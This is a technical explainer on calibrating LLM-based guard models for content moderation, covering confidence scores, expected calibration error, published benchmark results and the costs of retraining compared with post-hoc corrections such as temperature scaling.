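# Calibrating guard models after training: the cost of retraining and the methods that need no labelled validation data

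## What does it mean for a guard model's score to be calibrated?

A guard model is a classifier that labels text passing between a user and an AI system as safe or unsafe. Most guard models today are language models further trained for this task. The system's operator uses the guard to check requests, answers, or both, and blocks those labelled unsafe. Each label comes with a probability, and the guard is calibrated when these probabilities match how often its labels are right. For example, of 1,000 messages labelled with 80% confidence, about 800 should have the correct label.

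Guard models are often poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on twelve public datasets and found that they tend to be overconfident, meaning their probabilities are higher than their accuracy. A developer can try to fix this by retraining the model. It takes less compute to leave the model unchanged and correct its output probabilities, which is called post-hoc calibration.

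### How a guard model produces a probability

Most later guards follow the design of *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a language model with seven billion parameters that Meta fine-tuned on prompts and responses labelled by its own red team. The guard receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. It first outputs a single token (a word or a piece of one), either "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates.

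Prompt classification assesses the user's message, and response classification assesses the assistant's reply in light of that message. The same model does both, with different wording in the instruction. The two classifications can differ within one conversation. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

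A language model assigns a raw number, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary before it outputs anything. To get a probability out of a guard, developers keep the logits of the two label tokens, ignore all the others, and apply the softmax function, which turns a set of numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If the logit z is 4.0 for "unsafe" and 1.5 for "safe", then p(unsafe) is e^4.0 / (e^1.5 + e^4.0) = 54.6 / (4.5 + 54.6), or 0.92. The guard predicts "unsafe", and its confidence, the probability of the label it predicts, is 0.92. Swapping the two logits lowers p(unsafe) to 0.08 and changes the label to "safe", but the confidence is still 0.92. With two labels, confidence cannot fall below 0.5.

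Much of the work on calibration uses log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio p(unsafe)/p(safe). For a two-token guard, they equal the difference between the two logits, which is 2.5 in the example. Log-odds of zero mean that the guard gives both labels the same probability. Probabilities close to zero or one are easier to tell apart on this scale. For example, log-odds of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995. Corrections are also easier to describe. Dividing the log-odds by a number above one moves every probability towards one half, and adding a constant shifts every input towards the same label.

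Guards differ in the labels they use and the scores they make available. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) checks one type of harm at a time and compares the tokens "Yes" and "No". Its formula divides the token scores by a temperature that could be adjusted to correct them, though its developers left it at 1 in their experiments. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in a strict mode and as safe in a loose one. Its output is a line of formatted text in which the verdict comes after the first token, but anyone who has the weights can apparently still get a score from the verdict token. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports ranking and calibration figures for Qwen3Guard that require a score for every input. Wang and Li (2025) therefore seem to overstate the problem in *OpenGuardrails* when they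 argue that nobody can set a continuous threshold on Qwen3Guard because its first token carries no verdict. The operator has no probability to correct when a closed service returns only a decision, as Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out in *CorrectGuard* that commercial guards often do.

### Measuring calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) formally defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, its label is correct with probability p given that its confidence is p. That probability is taken over a particular population of inputs, so calibration depends on the guard's traffic as well as the guard itself. The same guard can be well calibrated on everyday questions and poorly calibrated on jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get around safety rules.

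Researchers check calibration by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. They need bins because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated guard's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident guard's points fall below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from five inputs or five thousand. Papers often include a histogram of confidence next to the diagram to show these counts.

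Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

In this sum, n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a guard makes 100 predictions that fall into two bins. The high-confidence bin holds 80 predictions with an average confidence of 0.97, and 68 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other bin holds 20 predictions with an average confidence of 0.65, and 13 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The high-confidence bin contributes 0.80 × |0.85 − 0.97| = 0.096 and the other contributes 0.20 × |0.65 − 0.65| = 0, so the ECE is 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points.

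Liu and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1. For a guard with two labels, seven of these are always empty because they cover confidences below one half. The choice of bins affects the result. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) also point out in *V-ECE* that the estimate of calibration error is biased upwards and comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, if a bin holds ten predictions at a confidence of 0.85, eight or nine of them can be right but not eight and a half, so the bin shows a gap of at least five percentage points between confidence and accuracy, however well calibrated the guard is. A difference of a point or two between guards on a few hundred examples is therefore little evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

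ECE usually pools the two labels, so it can miss miscalibration within each label, which matters particularly for guards. Suppose a guard makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.90, half of them "unsafe" and half "safe". If 40 of the "unsafe" labels and all 50 of the "safe" ones are right, the accuracy is 90% and the ECE is zero. But only 80% of the inputs with a p(unsafe) of 0.90 are unsafe, and none of those with a p(unsafe) of 0.10 are. An operator who blocks on p(unsafe) would therefore benefit from drawing the reliability diagram for that probability too.

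Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between p(unsafe) and the true label, counted as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Negative log-likelihood is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the guard gave to the correct label, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a guard gives an unsafe input a p(unsafe) of 0.01 instead of 0.35, the Brier penalty for that input rises from 0.42 to 0.98, while the log-likelihood penalty rises from 1.05 to 4.6. Both measures also improve when a guard gets better at separating safe from unsafe inputs, so a lower value does not prove that the guard is better calibrated.

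### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A guard ranks well if it gives riskier inputs higher scores, but a guard can rank well without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. In two hypothetical examples, one input in ten is unsafe. Guard A gives every input a p(unsafe) of 0.10. It labels every input safe with a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero even though it detects no unsafe inputs. Guard B gives every unsafe input 0.99 and every safe input 0.90. It ranks the inputs perfectly, and a threshold of 0.95 would separate the two groups without error. At the usual threshold of 0.5, however, it labels every input unsafe, is right 10% of the time, and has an ECE of 81 points.

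Real systems show milder versions of both. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7 points, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Qwen3Guard shows the opposite pattern. In tests by Lek and colleagues, its largest version had the highest average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking across all thresholds, at 94.1 out of 100. Their own LLaDA-Guard scored 92.7 but had a lower ECE, 8.8 points against 13.8 for Qwen3Guard.

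The simplest post-hoc corrections divide all log-odds by the same positive number or add the same constant to each, which leaves the inputs in the same order. Such a correction could fix guard B's scores, but it couldn't help guard A, whose scores hold no information about which inputs are unsafe.

### What operators use the score for

Operators most often use a guard's score to block content that reaches a threshold. In the platform that Wang and Li describe, the administrator chooses the value of p(unsafe) at which the guard blocks an input, with presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A lower threshold catches more borderline cases but also blocks more harmless ones. *PGuard* (2026), which covers images as well as text, has a separate threshold for each category of harm and different settings for queries and responses. According to *FlexGuard* (2026), most moderation models still treat safety as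 a yes-or-no question, which serves operators poorly when they want different degrees of strictness.

Calibration lets an operator calculate the blocking threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If letting an unsafe message through is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, blocking is better whenever 9 × p(unsafe) exceeds 1 − p(unsafe), or p(unsafe) is above 0.1. This calculation is only useful if one in ten messages that score 0.1 is unsafe. An operator with labelled examples can manage without calibration by trying thresholds until the rate of false alarms is tolerable, but the scores still need some spread. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1% of safe inputs, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the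 share of unsafe inputs that it catches.

Operators also use the score to pass uncertain cases to a human or a stronger model, which is called deferral. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla, refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. It sends any remaining prompt to review if the most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less, and allows the rest. If an overconfident guard gives nearly every prediction a probability above 0.9, almost nothing reaches the reviewers, however many of those predictions are wrong.

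The third use is logging. *PGuard* streams its risk scores to other applications along with the text that the AI system generates. If the scores are calibrated, the log can be used to estimate how many messages are unsafe. For example, if 10,000 messages have an average p(unsafe) of 0.04, about 400 of them are unsafe. Faulkner and colleagues warn of a corresponding danger in estimating how often a guard is right, because systematic errors in the individual probabilities carry over into the totals.

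### Two times to correct a guard, and three data situations

Training-time calibration changes the model's weights so that its own scores are calibrated. *UniGuard* (2026) evaluates a newly trained guard with 0.6 billion parameters, using ECE as one of two main measures. The guard's ECE is on average 35 points lower than that of a Qwen3Guard model of the same size. Its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, is also 45 points higher, so some of the improvement in ECE probably comes from more correct labels rather than less confident probabilities.

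Post-hoc calibration leaves the trained model's weights unchanged and passes its scores through a formula, often one with a single adjustable number. Liu and colleagues focused on these methods to avoid the computation needed to train new guards. How an operator can set the number in the formula depends on what data they have.

An operator who has labelled examples, meaning inputs with known correct labels, can compare the labels with the guard's scores and hold some examples back to check the result. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, uses labelled examples. All the post-hoc methods that Guo and colleagues review need such a set, and they assume that it comes from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive later.

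An operator may have only unlabelled traffic, meaning real inputs and the guard's scores for them, but no record of which inputs are unsafe. Privacy rules can keep the traffic unlabelled permanently. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft note that major AI platforms offer settings with zero data retention or restricted human review, so software may process a message that no person is allowed to read. Batch calibration can still correct each score using the guard's average output over a batch of inputs. However, the operator cannot infer the base rate, the share of inputs that are unsafe, from that average, because a high average may mean either that the guard is biased towards "unsafe" or that many of the inputs are unsafe.

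An operator with no data, for example before the launch of a new product, has only the guard and its instructions. Contextual calibration runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats the resulting probabilities as a bias to remove.

Calculating ECE requires accuracy, which cannot be measured without labels. An operator with only unlabelled traffic, or no data, can therefore apply a correction but cannot measure whether it made the scores better or worse on their own traffic.

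## How far are guard models' scores from the truth?

Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of their nine guards, before any correction, on twelve public safety datasets, which have the labels needed to measure calibration. Six of the guards classify both prompts and responses: Meta's Llama Guard 1, 2 and 3, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard. The other three classify only responses: MD-Judge from Shanghai AI Lab and two classifiers from HarmBench, a benchmark of jailbreak attacks. Seven of the datasets contain prompts, four contain responses, and one pairs jailbreak prompts with the responses they produced. Guards and datasets divide unsafe content into different categories, so the test covers only the choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

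No guard was well calibrated on average. Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10 points as poor, and the lowest averages were 14.4 for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 for responses (MD-Judge). A guard with an average confidence of 97% and an ECE of 14.4 points, all from overconfidence, would be right about 83% of the time. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 5.0 on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones in similar wording, and 33.8 on an OpenAI moderation dataset.

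ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so Liu and colleagues also plotted the confidences. Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidences above 90% on most prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset. Llama Guard 1 labelled only about 72% of the prompts correctly. But the paper's appendix lists the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge as not overconfident.

The three Llama Guards had higher miss rates than false-alarm rates on almost every dataset that has both safe and unsafe labels. Llama Guard 1, for example, missed 61% of the unsafe WildGuardMix prompts but flagged only 2% of the safe ones. The one exception was Llama Guard 3 on HarmBench responses, where it flagged 35% of the safe ones and missed 4% of the unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that these guards are mainly overconfident when they predict "safe". More than 2% of the messages with a p(unsafe) of 0.02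 may therefore be unsafe.

### Datasets with only one label

Two of the seven prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests (100 prompts) and HarmBench (239), contain only harmful prompts. A guard that labels every prompt unsafe with 100% confidence therefore has an ECE of zero on them. A guard that is less confident about a borderline prompt has a higher ECE, even if its lower confidence would be justified in real traffic. On these datasets, ECE mostly measures how strongly the guard favours one label. Hu found the same effect after splitting a mixed dataset by true label. A general-purpose model that flagged too much had an ECE of 3 points on harmful items and 73 on benign ones.

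The table shows average ECE in percentage points. The middle column is recalculated from Liu and colleagues' figures for the five prompt datasets that have both labels.

| Guard | Seven prompt datasets | Five with both labels | Four response datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
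| Llama Guard 1 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0 |

Without the two datasets that contain only unsafe examples, WildGuard no longer ranks first, and the gap between the best and worst guard shrinks from 14 points to 5. Llama Guard 1 improves most, because its ECE on the HarmBench prompts was 68.1.

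### Jailbreak prompts

ECE was highest on the prompts in the jailbreak dataset, where the six guards that classify prompts averaged 50.8 points. On the responses to those prompts, the nine guards averaged 20.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary text than the responses do. The guards' lean towards "safe" may again explain part of the difference, since the prompts come from attempts to obtain harmful content and presumably nearly all of them are unsafe.

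WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 and an ECE of 34.9 on the jailbreak prompts. If both figures describe the same predictions, most of the ECE came from underconfidence, meaning labels were right more often than their probabilities implied. An F1 of 92.8 means that at most 13.4% of the labels were wrong. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can add at most 13.4 points to the ECE, and underconfidence must account for at least 21 points. Liu and colleagues take the high ECE as a reason to doubt WildGuard's reliability in real use, but it does not show that the model was confidently wrong.

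### Guards tested in 2026

Lek and colleagues measured twelve existing guards to compare them with their own. They used three prompt datasets, three response datasets and PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The second column of figures, recalculated from their results, leaves out PHTest because all its prompts are safe, the opposite problem to SimpleSafetyTests.

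| Guard | Average ECE, seven datasets | Without PHTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8 | 8.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.6 | 13.6 |
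| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8 | 22.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8 | 19.2 |

The smaller Granite Guardian, an IBM model, comes last largely because of PHTest, whose prompts are all harmless. The model labelled only 28% of them correctly, with an ECE of 65.4. Without PHTest, WildGuard comes first and Llama Guard 3 falls from first place to fourth. In the other paper, WildGuard benefits from datasets that contain only unsafe examples.

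Newer and larger guards are not consistently better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 has a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3, and the largest ShieldGemma has a higher ECE than the middle-sized version. Llama Guard 4's average negative log-likelihood is also higher, at 1.69 against 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. A guard that gave every input a probability of one half would get 0.69, so Llama Guard 4 must have made some mistakes with extreme confidence, which its ECE of 12.7 barely reflects.

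### Why averages from different papers don't compare

The papers that reported 14.4 for WildGuard in 2024 and 10.9 in 2026 tested the same released model, so the lower figure doesn't mean the model improved. Liu and colleagues averaged over prompt datasets only, whereas Lek and colleagues mixed prompts and responses. The average also depends on which datasets the researchers picked, because the share of unsafe items ranges from 13% in ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, to 65% in the Aegis test set.

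Two papers can report different ECEs for the same guard on the same prompts. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested many of the same guards as the earlier paper. Llama Guard 1 missed 49.8% of the 239 HarmBench prompts in both papers, but its ECE was 68.1% in the earlier one and 43.6% in *ExpGuard*. Overconfidence alone could not raise the ECE above the 49.8% error rate, so the higher figure can be right only if the guard's average confidence in its correct "unsafe" labels was about 64% or less. Llama Guard 2 and 3 each had the same miss rate in both papers and a much lower ECE in *ExpGuard*. The two groups probably obtained the probabilities differently or sorted them into bins differently.

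The two 2026 papers agree more closely with each other than with Liu and colleagues. On ToxicChat, WildGuard's ECE is 19.8 according to Liu and colleagues, 8.0 according to Lek and colleagues, and 5.6 according to Choi and colleagues. For Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, the figures are 13.9, 7.7 and 7.5. The true values may therefore be closer to the lower figures. Comparisons within a paper look more dependable than the ECE values themselves. In all three papers, for example, WildGuard's ECE is at least six times as high on the OpenAI dataset as on XSTest. If an operator's traffic resembles neither dataset, they can't tell from these averages how well WildGuard would be calibrated on it.

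### Where the overconfidence comes from

One proposed cause is training on hard labels, which mark each example as entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Training usually minimizes the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that keeps falling as the probability of the given label approaches one. If a guard already labels an unsafe prompt correctly with log-odds of 3, or a probability of 0.953, raising the log-odds to 6 increases the probability to 0.998 and cuts the penalty from 0.049 to 0.002. Training therefore keeps rewarding higher confidence after the label is right, even on examples that people would disagree about.

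The two Aegis guards show how much the labelling of uncertain cases can matter. NVIDIA's annotators had a "needs caution" category for these cases, which the Defensive version counts as unsafe and the Permissive version counts as safe. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Defensive version had an ECE of 30.2 on the OpenAI dataset, against 15.7 for the Permissive version. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the Defensive version had the lower ECE, at 8.0 against 12.6.

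Lek and colleagues attribute poor calibration to a narrow training target. Most guards learn to predict a single verdict token, so they can rely on a few telling words and ignore the rest. To test this, the researchers revealed XSTest prompts to each guard a tenth at a time. Conventional guards often jumped from a low p(unsafe) to near certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared, while the scores of LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well each label explains the whole text, rose more gradually. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that predicting a verdict token causes poor calibration. They also made LLaDA-Guard predict a verdict token directly, using the same weights, but compared only ranking and F1, not ECE. MD-Judge is a possible exception, since it also predicts a verdict but was not overconfident in Liu and colleagues' plots.

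Another proposed cause of miscalibration is that the responses a guard model classifies may be unlike those it was trained on. Llama Guard was trained on responses from Meta's own models, and Aegis-Guard on responses from Mistral. When Liu and colleagues split the jailbreak responses by the model that wrote them, Llama Guard 1 had an ECE of 10.5 on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4 on those from Solar, another open model. WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers, which were trained on responses from a wider range of models, had the lowest average ECEs over the ten models, between 18.6 and 20.1.

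That evidence is suggestive but weak. Each group has only 33 to 69 responses, few enough for chance to inflate the ECE considerably. The HarmBench classifiers also had an advantage, because the responses come from the validation set that their developers used. WildGuard had wider training, but its ECE still ranged from 9.2 to 37.3 depending on which model generated the responses. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of the generating model more directly by training their guard on responses from a stronger model. The guard's F1 rose from 92.7 to 94.5 on specialist responses and fell from 78.5 to 74.3 on public datasets, but they didn't report how calibration changed.

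Guards may also judge a response partly by the prompt. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, for 250 pairs. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard labelled the response unsafe 42 percentage points more often, and WildGuard 31 points. The rate hardly changed for NemoGuard, which uses separate instructions for prompts and responses. Yet NemoGuard's average ECE on the three response datasets was slightly higher than WildGuard's, so this fault cannot explain much of the difference in ECE between the two.

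Another proposed cause is input unlike the training data, such as jailbreak prompts. Their length does not seem to explain the high ECE, because when Liu and colleagues divided them into three length bands, the ECE of the Llama Guards was high in all three and lowest for the longest prompts. *ExpGuard* adds the example of questions about finance, medicine and law, where technical terms can hide a harmful request. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 19.7 on these prompts, compared with an average of 9.7 on the public prompt datasets that have both labels. All seven existing guards that classify prompts had a higher ECE on the specialist prompts than on the public ones, though two of the Llama Guards did better on specialist responses than on public ones. *UniGuard* likewise treats overconfidence on unfamiliar input formats as the more harmful error.

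Guards are also miscalibrated on data similar to their training data, so unfamiliar input cannot be the whole explanation. In Liu and colleagues' tests, WildGuard had an ECE of 19.7 on prompts from the test portion of WildGuardMix, the dataset built to train it. Aegis-Guard Permissive had an ECE of 22.6 on the Aegis test set, higher than on any of the other four prompt datasets that contain both safe and unsafe prompts. Several guards are confident even when the input is blank.

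## Why is retraining a guard model costly?

Liu and colleagues chose post-hoc corrections to save computation, but other developers' figures suggest that computation is usually the smallest cost of retraining. Labelled examples and retesting can cost far more. Many operators also lack access to the weights or the training data.

### Computation

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that training its seven-billion-parameter guard took about five hours on four A100 data-centre processors (GPUs), or about 20 GPU-hours. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, values an A100 at $4 an hour, which puts the WildGuard run at about $80.

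Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for training. It keeps a layer's original weights W fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. Training changes only B and A. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the number in W. This mainly saves memory, because the training software stores gradients only for the weights that change.

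*CompanionSafe* (2026) used LoRA to adapt Llama Guard 3 to conversations with AI companions, which took half an hour on eight GPUs. Training the guard in *RealGuard* (2026), which has hidden reasoning steps, took longer even with LoRA, partly because it involved ten passes through the data. The most expensive example is *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which trained all the weights of a guard that also covers images, then added several scoring layers. The costs in the table are calculated at $4 per GPU-hour for every run, which is probably too low for the H200s, a newer type of GPU.

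| Guard | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard 8B (LoRA) | 8 H200s, 30 minutes | 4 | $16 |
| WildGuard 7B | 4 A100s, 5 hours | 20 | $80 |
| RealGuard 1B (LoRA) | 4 GPUs, 6 hours | 24 | $96 |
| RealGuard 8B (LoRA) | 4 GPUs, 30 hours | 120 | $480 |
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 8 H200s, 44 hours | 352 | $1,408 |

Developers usually need more than one training run. Rao and colleagues tried several learning rates and base models, and the RealGuard figures leave out tuning. But ten runs of WildGuard would cost only about $800. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifying prompts, and all the rented GPU time for the study, including follow-up experiments, cost $88.60.

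### Labelled examples

Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses for the first Llama Guard. Each pair needed four labels: whether the prompt was safe, whether the response was safe, and a category for each. Meta used about three quarters of the pairs for training. Inan and colleagues do not report how much the labelling cost.

WildGuard provides enough detail for a rough estimate of the cost of human labels. Rao and colleagues paid their annotators $4,305 in total, mostly to label 1,725 test items and check 500 training items. That is about $1.90 per item, with three people judging each one. (The paper also gives a rate of $2.50 per item, which doesn't fit the total.) At $1.90 each, human labels for all 86,759 training items would have cost about $165,000, roughly 2,000 times the cost of the GPU time. More than half of the items are prompts without a response,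 which would be cheaper to label, but even a tenth of $165,000 would be far more than the $80 for GPU time.

Rao and colleagues avoided most of this expense by using GPT-4 to label the data. In the check of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' majority label 92% of the time for harmful prompts, but only 82% of the time for harmful responses. A guard trained on such labels learns some of GPT-4's mistakes, and its probabilities may match GPT-4's labels better than people's.

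The Qwen team also used models to label most of the 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard. Several large Qwen models voted on each label, and the team checked the method against a small set labelled by people. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team then split the data in half, trained a strict and a loose model on each half, and used them to relabel the other half. It labelled examples "controversial" when the strict and loose models disagreed. It then did another round of relabelling with a 32-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The team therefore had to train several models to prepare the data before it could train the final guard.

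Existing labels may also need correcting. For *Protect* (2025), a set of guard models for businesses, a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly on examples wrongly marked as violations.

Machine labelling replaces some of the human work with computation. The clearest figures are for two medical language models, of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, rather than a guard. *MedPsy* (2026) reports that generating their data took about 8,000 GPU-hours, while supervised fine-tuning took only 100.

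For a guard of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the data usually costs more than the training run, whether people or models label it. LoRA doesn't change this, since it lowers only the cost of the run. Starting from an existing guard can reduce the number of labels needed. When Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on a fifth of the ToxicChat training data, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all of it. Some guards also need little training data from the start, as in *UniGuard*.

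### Access to weights and data

A developer who only wants better-calibrated scores may be able to reuse the old training examples and pay only for computation and testing. Outsiders often don't have those examples. In 2024, Rao and colleagues listed nine safety classifiers with downloadable weights, and only three had public training data. Llama Guard's data was not public, so an operator who wants to retrain it has to collect new examples or use a public dataset whose labels may follow different rules.

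An operator who uses a commercial moderation service usually has no access to the model's weights. Inan and colleagues criticized the moderation services of the time because customers could not fine-tune them. A post-hoc correction needs only the model's scores, but Liu and colleagues left commercial services out of their tests because the services' scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

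### When the policy changes

Retraining becomes a recurring cost when the operator's policy, the written rules on what is unsafe, keeps changing. If a company decides to allow questions about recreational drugs that it used to block, every training example of such a question now has the wrong label, and a guard trained on the old labels will keep blocking these questions with high confidence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

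The moderators in *Case as Judge* (2026) relabel only the cases that a new rule affects, which they find using keywords and a search for similar texts. The system compares new content with a library of past cases, so the corrected labels take effect without any training. But building the first library still took twenty senior moderators five rounds of work.

Another solution is a guard that reads the policy each time it classifies something. Llama Guard can do this to some extent, because its instructions contain the list of forbidden categories. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when Inan and colleagues added descriptions and a few examples. Llama Guard 4 is less flexible in practice. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) notes that its standard software always applies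 the model's own policy, so the researchers had to override it to test the rules of the social network Bluesky.

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to judge content against a policy that the developer supplies along with the content. It released two versions in October 2025, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and anyone can download the weights. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Changing the rules only requires editing the text of the policy.

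*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from. An internal OpenAI tool that works the same way scored 52.2%.

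OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Results on ToxicChat are consistent with this. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 score of 79.3, while Qwen3Guard, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 82.8 in its loose mode. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different instructions and Qwen3Guard scored 68.9 in its strict mode.

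The second limitation is that gpt-oss-safeguard needs a lot of time and computation. Written reasoning is slow even in smaller guards. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), it added 171% to the time per query, or 35% when the researchers limited it to one sentence. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to select the content its internal tool examines, but this kind of reasoning has still taken up as much as 16% of the total computation in some of its product launches. An operator with a lot of traffic may find it cheaper to retrain a small guard occasionally than to run a large one on every message. *CoPE* (2025) offers a compromise, a much smaller model that also takes the policy as input and runs on a single GPU.

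After a policy change, a post-hoc correction fitted to labels that are now wrong also needs new labels, but fitting a single number takes far fewer examples than training a guard model.

### Testing the new model

Temperature scaling can't move any log-odds across zero, so every label at the usual threshold of 0.5 stays the same. An operator who uses a different threshold can convert it so that the guard blocks the same messages as before. At a temperature of 2, for example, a threshold of 0.70 becomes about 0.60.

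Retraining offers no such guarantee. All inputs pass through the same weights, so an update that corrects the score of one prompt also shifts the scores of others, and those near the threshold can change label. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples in a balanced training set made the guard reclassify some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. (The direction is not entirely clear, since the report later describes the model with extra safe examples as the strict one.)

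Small changes to the training data can have large effects. When Rao and colleagues removed the real user prompts from WildGuard's training set, about 2% of the examples, the model's F1 score on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. Retraining can also make a guard worse on one benchmark while its average score improves. The Qwen team's final relabelling raised their guard's average F1 on responses, but in loose mode its score on XSTest fell from 93.7 to 92.4.

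A developer therefore has to test a retrained guard again, including on kinds of content that the retraining was not meant to affect. Testing on public datasets is quick. *Safety Through Reasoning* reports 0.019 seconds per query for guards without written reasoning, and at that rate 10,000 examples take about three minutes on eight GPUs. Tests on realistic traffic cost more, because people have to label the new examples and the guard may have to run inside a complete system. The main experiments in *MAS-Guard*, which compared guards for three AI agents, cost about $14,000 in GPU time and model fees.

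### Does fine-tuning damage guard models?

Fine-tuning can make general-purpose language models less safe even when the training data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat gave more harmful responses after training on ordinary instructions and answers.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, also fine-tuned three guards, each on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts. The share of prompts refused fell from 85% to zero for Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, but rose from 5% to 15% for Llama Guard 3. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data can destroy a guard's ability to recognize harm.

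The experiment is weak evidence about retraining for calibration. Alpaca contains no safety labels, so it trains a guard to answer questions instead of classifying them. Hossain and colleagues also looked for keywords that signal a refusal, whereas a guard normally outputs a label. Before any fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard 3's outputs counted as neither refusing nor complying, which suggests that the test missed most of what the guard does. They did not measure accuracy or ECE on labelled data. Granite Guardian's total collapse after fewer than 200 training steps might be due to a technical fault.

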